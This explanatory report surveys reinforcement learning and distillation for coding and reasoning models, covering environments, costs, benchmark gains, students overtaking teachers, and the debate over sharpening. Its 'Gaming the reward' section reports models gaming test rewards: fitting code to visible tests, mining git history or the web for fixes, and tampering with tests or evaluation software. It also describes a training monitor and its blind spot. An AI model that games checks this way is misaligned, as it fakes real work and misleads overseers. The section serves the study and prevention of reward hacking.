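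Imitation doesn't always prepare a model well for reinforcement learning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes four attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on the work of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 before that training. None of the four resulting models improved over 100 rounds of it, while the original Qwen3-32B improved a great deal. The team didn't explain why.

Choosing problems of the right difficulty also helps. For maths and science, Z.AI kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Requiring that stronger models could solve them removed problems that were hard only because they were faulty. Together AI got its best results from a collection of coding tasks that ranged in difficulty, so there were usually some that the model could only just solve. With two other collections, the model often failed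 every attempt at a task and improved little.

### From single answers to whole repositories

In single-answer programming, the model reads a contest problem, reasons about it and writes one program. DeepCoder-14B trained on 24,000 such problems for two and a half weeks on 32 H100s, Nvidia chips then standard for AI training. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6%, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its low reasoning setting (60.9%). Part of this gain came from letting the model write longer answers at test time, since the trained model scored 57.8% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 60.6% with a limit of 64,000.

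Agentic coding is closer to a programmer's job. The model gets a repository, which is the full set of files for a software project, and a description of a bug or a missing feature. It then repeatedly issues a command, such as a search or a test run, reads the output and decides what to do next. DeepSWE-Preview had four tools, for running commands, searching, editing files and declaring the job finished. A rollout can include 100 such steps, and the reward comes only at the end. The update excludes the text that the tools printed, since the model did not write it.

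Each task needs an environment, a working copy of the repository where the model can run and change code. Developers build most of these from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project as "pull requests". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the procedure. A program finds a pull request that fixed a reported problem and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs everything in a container, an isolated software environment that can run on any server. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass once the program applies the real fix. If they don't, an AI agent tries to repair the setup.

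Most environments use fail-to-pass tests to check the new behaviour and pass-to-pass tests to check that the model hasn't broken what already worked.

AI has made these environments far easier to produce. Z.AI built more than 10,000 from real issues, in nine programming languages, and had language models write the code that interprets each project's test output. It also had AI agents invent several thousand command-line tasks. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how the public methods have grown. SWE-Gym was an early collection in 2025, SWE-smith produced tens of thousands of tasks by planting bugs in working code, and the Qwen team's SWE-Universe reached about a million in 2026.

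Running the environments also takes a lot of computing resources. Each training step for DeepSWE-Preview started 512 containers at once, for eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Parallel experiments brought the total to thousands of containers at a time, which crashed the software managing them, so the team moved the work to a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. *NitroBox* reports that creating, running and resetting containers takes a significant part of each rollout's time.

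The expensive AI chips can also sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. To avoid this, Z.AI generated attempts and updated the weights on separate chips, so that neither process had to wait for the other, and ran more than 1,000 attempts at a time. This meant the weights changed during long attempts, so Z.AI discarded any that began under weights that were too old. It also discarded attempts that failed because a container crashed, since training on them would have penalized good work.

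The newsletter writer codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated environments like these. Another newsletter, Daily Dose of DS, says the sandboxes came from 1.5 million different starting images. DeepSWE-Preview's 200 training steps imply about 100,000 containers, roughly one five-hundredth as many.

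### What the documented runs achieved

DeepSWE-Preview's developers trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, on 4,500 tasks, for six days on 64 H100s. They excluded tasks from any repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified to keep answers from leaking into training. The reward was 1 if the model's change passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

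Together AI published three scores for the trained model on SWE-bench Verified. Pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, rose from 23% to 42.2%. The headline figure of 59% comes from making 16 attempts at each task and submitting the one that looks best, chosen with the help of newly generated tests and a language model trained to tell right patches from wrong ones. Pass@16, the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts, was 71%. The gap between 59% and 71% is the share of tasks for which the model produced a correct patch but the selection picked a wrong one. Only the rise in pass@1 compares the trained model with its base on equal terms, though anyone who can run 16 attempts can also use selection.

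Imitation later improved the same base model, Qwen3-32B, more than reinforcement learning had. For *CoderForge-Preview*, Together AI had the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B make 258,000 attempts at 51,000 tasks, then trained Qwen3-32B to imitate 155,000 attempts that had passed their tests. The student reached 59.4% pass@1, so it did as well in one attempt as DeepSWE-Preview's best of 16. The comparison is uneven because CoderForge-Preview had a strong teacher and 11 times as many tasks. But reinforcement learning alone looks like the weaker choice for someone who wants a better 32-billion-parameter coding model and can download a good teacher.

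Both 2025 reinforcement learning runs were cheap by the standards of AI development. DeepCoder-14B took about 13,400 chip-hours and DeepSWE-Preview about 9,200. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that is roughly $34,000 and $23,000, not counting staff, failed experiments or the machines that ran the tests.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) shows what the method can add to a much stronger model. The October 2026 run started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot had already specialised for programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the result. The model went through 1,700 tasks written by human experts about once, with eight attempts per task, on 64 H200s, a successor to the H100. The team left the original weights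 unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, which makes training a model of this size much cheaper.

| Test | What it asks for | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixes that span several files | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | new features in existing projects | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | hard command-line work | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
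| Terminal-Bench 3 | longer and harder command-line work | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | complete systems, over several hours | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All the scores are pass@1. The DeepSWE in the table is a benchmark from the company Datacurve, unrelated to Together AI's model. Some gains rest on very few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from solving one task to solving five. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest test, is not statistically significant, but the improvement over all the tests together is very unlikely to be due to chance. For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the "before" scores come from public leaderboards. Mehta and colleagues measured only 26.5% for the untrained model on DeepSWE, which would make the gain there larger.

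Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.7 Code, scores 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to a Moonshot figure cited by codepointer. If the two test setups are comparable, an outside company with 1,700 tasks closed most of the gap in scores between K2.7 Code and K3. We can't tell from K3's score how much reinforcement learning on code contributes, because K3 also has a new architecture and new pre-training. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report, describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding work as a highlight of the model's later training.

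The reward in the Surge AI run may explain why so few tasks were enough. Each attempt earned the fraction of the requested checks it passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25, but an attempt that broke any existing test earned nothing. Partial credit helps when all eight attempts in a group fall short, because it can still rank them, while a pass/fail reward would give them all the same score and the model would learn nothing from them.

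Partial credit matters because the untrained model usually failed narrowly. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests, which would earn 0.88 with partial credit and 0 without. After training, the model put the functions where the specification required and passed all 137. But Mehta and colleagues did only one training run, so they can't say how much of the gain came from partial credit and how much from the tasks.

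*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The reward was also stricter, given only when the tests passed. Training failed although the environments worked and the tests were sound. This is the expected result for a weak model on hard tasks, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal, but the small number of tasks may also have been a problem.

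Whether gains like these are new abilities, or old ones that the model now uses more reliably, is a separate dispute.

### Gaming the reward

A test suite checks only the final state of the files, so training reinforces any method that passes. A model can pass by fixing the bug, but also by copying the original fix from the internet or the project's history, writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests, or editing the tests.

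The Qwen team measured how often its Qwen-Turbo model did such things during training. The team had already removed later commits (saved changes that might reveal the fix) from each project's history and switched off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. About 60% of all attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
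| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts in which the model tampered with the tests passed less often than average. *The Verification Horizon* takes this as a sign that the precautions worked, although a model may also be more likely to tamper when it is already stuck. Attempts in which the model retrieved the solution passed much more often than average, so training still reinforced looking for answers.

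The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits. When it finds a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original pull request, it lowers the reward for the tokens involved. An AI reviewer regularly looks through recent attempts for new tricks and adds them to the list. The next table splits the passes of a model trained without the monitor and one trained with it:

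| Test | No monitor: clean passes | No monitor: flagged passes | Monitor: clean passes | Monitor: flagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 41.4% | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 23.8% | 66.3% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 0.1% |

The model that cheated has the higher total score on all three tests. On SWE-bench Verified it passed 77.8% of the time, against 65.7% for the monitored model, but more than half of the cheating model's passes came from attempts that the monitor flagged. Late in training, its clean score, which counts only unflagged passes, fell sharply while its total stayed high, which means that further training was making it worse at the actual work. A large rise on a coding benchmark after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the model passed.

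The figures for the monitored model also have a weakness, because the same monitor was used to set the penalty during training and to produce the count afterwards. If the model learned a trick that the monitor doesn't detect, the table would show a clean pass whenever the model used it.

Hiding the tests blocks some of these routes. In the Surge AI run, the model never saw the tests for the behaviour it had to add, so it couldn't write code to fit them. It also got zero reward if it broke any existing test, which kept it from breaking old features to add new ones.

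Tests can also reward the wrong thing when the model isn't cheating. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or pointed to private discussions on Slack. It also found tests that checked something other than the stated problem or expected a spelling mistake in the output. The team used an AI judge to explore each environment and filter out such tasks. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so some tasks seemed hard only because they were flawed. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

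In Together AI's training, an agent might fix the bug early, fail to detect that it had, keep changing unrelated files until it ran out of time, and still pass. Rewarding such attempts taught the model to make aimless edits, and training eventually collapsed. Together AI solved this by ignoring every attempt that hit a limit on time, length or number of steps, so the model could earn a reward only by submitting its work.

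Some programming has no adequate tests. A web page, for example, can run without errors and still look terrible. For such work, the Qwen team first used an AI judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. The model learned to write longer and longer styling code because this judge scored it higher. A second judge, which clicked through the finished page in a browser, gave better results, and the code stayed about the same length.

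## How can a student overtake its teacher?

Distillation usually leaves a student below its teacher. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B and raised its average score on four mathematics competitions from about 15% to 41%. On-policy distillation from the improved model then raised Qwen3-1.7B from 6% to 20% and Qwen3-0.6B from 1% to 9%, both smaller gains than the teacher's.

Ordinary distillation also trains the student to match the teacher, not surpass it, because its loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities are equal. To overtake the teacher reliably, the student needs information that the teacher's probabilities don't contain. This information can come from a test suite, other teachers, or an earlier version of the same teacher.

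All the scores below are pass@1, so they don't show which model would solve more problems if both had many attempts.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A student can overtake its teacher most directly by imitating it first and then switching to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives full reward to any solution that passes the tests, even one the teacher would have been unlikely to produce.

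Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) document a case at Nvidia in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on text written mainly by DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters. The data included 2.8 million answers to programming problems. They then ran five rounds of reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task. The table gives the student's scores on two editions of LiveCodeBench. Version 5 covers contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and version 6 continues to May 2025.

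| Stage | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 66.1% | 63.1% |
| Human preferences | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Exact instructions | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Contest programming | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| Bug fixing (final model) | 77.5% | 74.6% |
| Teacher, R1-0528 | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The largest gain came from the human-preference round, even though it contained no programming problems. In that round, a separate 72-billion-parameter model, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, supplied the reward. It usually gave low scores to answers over the 12,000-token limit, so the student learned to repeat itself less. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to this, because more concise reasoning makes better use of the 64,000 tokens the test allows. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from ability that the student already had but couldn't fully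 use because its reasoning was too long-winded.

The contest-programming round then added two to three points, enough for the student to pass its teacher, R1-0528, on version 6. The round used 9,800 problems and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. The teacher still influenced this round, because the team had removed any problem that R1-0528 failed in all eight attempts. The student could become more reliable than its teacher on problems the teacher sometimes got wrong, but this round gave it no practice on problems the teacher never solved.

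The student's final lead is small, at seven or eight problems out of 279 on version 5 and about six out of 454 on version 6. Version 6 covers version 5's dates, so the two models seem to have been about level on the 175 newest problems, at 70% for the student and 71% for the teacher. The student's lead was larger on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test built from newer contests. On problems from early 2025, it scored 71.6% to the teacher's 57.3% on the easy ones and 16.3% to 6.7% on the medium ones. The student's scores average eight attempts per problem. For other models the team used published figures where it could, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the gap.

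The student, with about a fiftieth of the teacher's parameters, overtook it at contest programming, but the teacher remained well ahead on other kinds of work. R1-0528, the teacher, scored 57.6% to the student's 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, and 81.0% to 69.6% on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions need broad scientific knowledge. It also led by four points on AIME 2025.

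The recipe also does not guarantee that a student will overtake its teachers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter successor that scored 87.2% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. That is between the scores of two models that wrote its mathematics training data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (88.7%) and gpt-oss-120b (87.0%).

### Merging several specialists

Reinforcement learning in one field can make a model worse in another. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model on human preferences, its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%, and a later round of training had to repair the loss. Many developers now avoid this by training a separate model for each field and merging them into one.

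The specialists all start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and each goes through reinforcement learning in its own field. The student usually starts from that checkpoint too. Merging the specialists into the student is ordinary on-policy distillation, except that each rollout goes to the specialist for its field. Because the models share an origin, their probabilities are already close when merging begins.

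The method has spread quickly among developers of large open-weight models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, each with 250 billion parameters. These teachers don't all fit on the AI chips at once, so the system keeps one loaded and swaps in the others from ordinary memory when a prompt needs them.

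Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared merging with its alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering:

| Test | Before | Specialist | Merged student | One mixed training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 45.4% | 54.8% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 54.5% | 63.7% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| IFBench | 42.7% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
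| IFEval | 84.2% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.8% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% |

On average across the three fields, the merged student recovered 94% of the specialists' gains, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on all the tasks mixed together and 33% for averaging the specialists' weights. The merged student beat a specialist on only one test, AIME 2026, by the equivalent of half a problem. Its main advantage is that it comes close to each specialist in that specialist's own field.

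The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares a much larger student, a merged model of 309 billion parameters, with its best teacher on each of 12 tests. The student leads on eight. In five of these the teacher was a separate specialist model, and the largest lead was 1.8 points, in a competition with 30 problems. The teacher in the other three was an earlier checkpoint of the student itself. The student trails its best teacher by 6.3 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

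Xiaomi also adds a reward for correct results to the teacher's score by default. If $A_t$ is the usual advantage from distillation and $A_{\text{outcome}}$ the advantage from checking the finished answer, training uses

$$A_t + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the check. A correct answer can then gain probability even where the specialist disapproves of how the student got there. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5, as a way to free the student from any single teacher's ceiling. Some of MiMo-V2-Flash's small leads may therefore come from the check and not from the merging.

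Merging can also be repeated. Xiaomi proposes giving the merged student further specialist training to produce better teachers for the next student. Each round could start from a higher level, but the gains depend on whether merging preserves what the specialists learned. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that a student can fail to recover some specialists' abilities, and got better results by starting from a blend of the specialists' weights and adjusting the blend during training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that new teachers can also erode what the student already knows. Nvidia counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

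### Going further than the teacher went

If a teacher was trained from a known starting model by reinforcement learning, comparing the two models shows which answers the training made more likely. A student can then be trained to favor those answers even more strongly than the teacher does. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward extrapolation.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the probabilities of the starting model, or reference, $\pi_T$ those of the teacher and $\pi_S$ those of the student. For whole answers $y$ that the student writes, training maximises the average of

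$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The left-hand term rewards answers that became more likely when the reference turned into the teacher. The right-hand term, averaged over the student's answers, is the reverse KL divergence from the reference, so it penalises the student for moving away from where it began. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ the reference cancels out, which leaves ordinary on-policy distillation. For any other value, collecting the logarithms gives

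$$-\log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_T(y)^{\lambda}}$$

Apart from a constant, the average of this expression is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the student and a distribution proportional to the denominator. That divergence is smallest when the two match, so the best possible student is

$$\pi_S(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_T(y)^{\lambda}$$

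Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference gives the right one a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 80%. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the right answer gets a weight of $0.5^{-0.25} \times 0.8^{1.25} = 0.900$ and the wrong one gets $0.5^{-0.25} \times 0.2^{1.25} = 0.159$. The student therefore gives the right answer $0.900 / 1.059 = 85\%$ of the time, more often than its teacher.

However, the formula also amplifies harmful changes. If reinforcement learning had lowered the teacher's probability for the right answer from 50% to 40%, the same $\lambda$ would give the student a probability of about 38%. Extrapolation helps only if the teacher's training mostly improved it.

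Yang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B with long reasoning switched off. They used GRPO to make one specialist in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled them back into the original model. They tested the results on four mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts per problem, and three sets of programming problems, with four attempts each. The figures are averages over each group of tests:

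| Training | Student before | Specialist | Ordinary distillation | With λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one teacher | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Programming, one teacher | 52.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics, two teachers | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| Programming, two teachers | 52.4% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 62.0% |

With two specialist teachers, extrapolation produced a single student that beat both of them on all seven tests, though some of the leads were under half a point. Training the mathematics specialist for longer did not match the result of extrapolation. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score from 46.0% to 46.9%, while 50 steps of extrapolation took the original model to 48.0%.

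Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 could make training unstable and reduce performance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens with a very large ratio of teacher to reference probability, even when the ratio is large for reasons unrelated to correctness. Extrapolated students also wrote longer answers, so part of their lead requires extra computation at the time of use.

The student did not overtake a much larger teacher. When Yang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 into the 4-billion-parameter model, extrapolation raised the mathematics average from 42.6% to 45.3%, but the teacher scored 59.7%. The reference was the student's original version, so its differences from the teacher reflected both the teacher's training and the gap in model size. In a separate experiment with smaller models, using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the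 reference worked better, but the team had no access to that version of the 30-billion-parameter teacher.

### Learning from a weaker model's improvement

A weak model can also help a stronger one. Reinforcement learning takes much less compute on a small model, because the model must generate many rollouts at every step. But it is hard to pass on what the small model learned without also passing on its limitations.

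Copying a small model outright does pass on its limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used R1-Distill-7B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. On AIME 2024, the student started at 56.7% and the teacher scored 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. The teacher's probabilities reflect both its useful training and the limits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the loss trains the student to match both.

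Feng and colleagues instead transfer only the change. JustRL-1.5B began as R1-Distill-1.5B, and both are available. For each token in the student's own rollout, software subtracts the logarithm of the earlier model's probability from the logarithm of the later one's. The result is positive where reinforcement learning made the token more likely and negative where it made the token less likely. The student trains on this signal, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the strong student before training and $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the two versions of the weak model, the best possible student is

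$$\pi_S(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the student is the same model as the weak model's earlier version, this becomes the formula for reward extrapolation, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$.

Suppose again that there are two answers. Reinforcement learning raises the weak model's probability for the right one from 20% to 40%, while the strong student already gives it 60%. If the student copied the weak model perfectly, its probability would fall to 40%. But the weak model's odds of being right rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. With $\alpha = 1$, applying that factor to the student raises its odds from 3:2 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

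Feng and colleagues applied the change from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B to three students:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

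Only Qwen3-1.7B started behind its teacher and overtook it. The other two started ahead and extended their lead, which is arguably more important because it shows that a model can improve by learning from one that is worse at the task. With another pair of small models, whose improved version scored 72.5% on AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.0% and R1-Distill-7B reached 61.2%. Both improved, but neither caught up with that teacher.

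Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 chips, or 32 chip-hours, not counting the training of JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had already done. Feng and colleagues compare their run with Polaris, a project that got a similar result by running reinforcement learning on the same model for at least a week on 32 such chips, or about 5,400 chip-hours. Feng's team also applied several such changes to one student in sequence, and the gains accumulated. However, the signal stayed in line with real accuracy only under certain conditions on answer length and the strength of the penalty. The two checkpoints don't determine how strong the penalty should be, so the team adjusted it during training.

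The same comparison, between the teacher and its base version, can help when the teacher is the stronger model. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong solution which concludes that water cooled to −5°C turns into steam. Ordinary distillation gave the words "into steam" a positive score. This can happen when the teacher gives a token a low probability but the student gives it an even lower one. For example, if the teacher gives it 1% and the student 0.1%, the usual score is +2.3. If the teacher's base version gave it 5%, comparing the teacher with that version gives −1.6, so training correctly makes the token less likely. In tests on mathematics, science and code, the method consistently beat ordinary on-policy distillation.

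### What this means for estimating a model's potential

Because a student can outscore its teacher, a developer can't assume that a small open-weight model will stay below the best teacher available, particularly in fields where a computer can check the answers. Most of the measured leads were a few points on narrow tests, though, and students far smaller than their teachers usually remained behind on broader work.

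A weaker model can also help improve a stronger one, so it isn't enough to look only for stronger teachers. Anyone who has versions of a small model from before and after reinforcement learning can use the difference between them to train a larger model, even one that is already better. Some developers publish both versions. Where they don't, an outsider can download a small model and run the reinforcement learning on it.

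## Are the gains new ability, and do they hold outside the benchmarks?

Almost every gain described so far is a rise in pass@1. Training can raise pass@1 by enabling a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or by making it reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers call the latter sharpening, and since 2025 they have disagreed about how much of the effect of reinforcement learning is due to it.

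### Many attempts by the original model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

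Arithmetic explains much of this. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, chance of failing 64 times in a row, so its pass@64 is already about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 becomes twelve times as high, but pass@64 can rise by only about four points.

The original model can overtake the trained one because training sometimes loses solutions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises that rate to 90% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, while pass@64 falls from 96% to 80%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how sharpening makes a model's attempts less varied and removes some of its rare solutions.

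With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. On AIME, random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On AIME 2024, the original model produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

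*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems from GSM8K that reinforcement learning appeared to fix. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose its most likely token, it got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

Pass@k does not always fall, though. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call this sharpening, because the original model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts.

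The broadest 2026 evidence for sharpening comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*. Yang compared 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they had started from. Each model made eight attempts per problem, and Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the part that comes from completing more answers within the token limit.
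- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the part that comes from problems on which the original model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further attempts and a closer reading of the answers, about five still counted as new.

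When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which the trained model both finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained model scored 68% on them and the original scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original scored 80%. Some reported gains in reasoning therefore come partly from models giving shorter answers.

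All 20 starting models already reasoned at length, and Yang notes that distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve. Reinforcement learning may add more to a model without this preparation.

### Problems the original model never solved

ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, reached the opposite conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises its finding that long training made some problems solvable that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yang's comparison includes a later model from the project, ProRL v2. On physics, at the token limit used in its training, all of its gain came from finishing. However, that result depends on how reach is defined, because reach excludes any problem on which the original model ran out of tokens. If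 those problems counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of new ability. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule turns "dff" into "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

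The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts. Given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it would rewrite "bae" directly as "a", a step that never occurred in its original training data. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so the model found these shortcuts without guidance.

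They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Supervised examples first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four rising levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training to seven of the nine circuits that needed it.

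In both experiments, a length limit made the hard problems hard. With more room, the starting models might have solved many of them step by step, as Qwen3-4B did for 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit. Part of the gain is therefore what Yang would call finishing. But the model shortened its solutions by learning operations it had not used before, so training did more than make familiar solutions more likely.

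The evidence from agents is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, with 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Zhai and colleagues treat this as a real expansion of ability, but if training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time.

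Another test is to sharpen the original model without any training reward. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above 1 and rescales the results, so likely answers become likelier. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 84% and 16%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) cites claims from several studies that this method recovers the gains of reinforcement learning.

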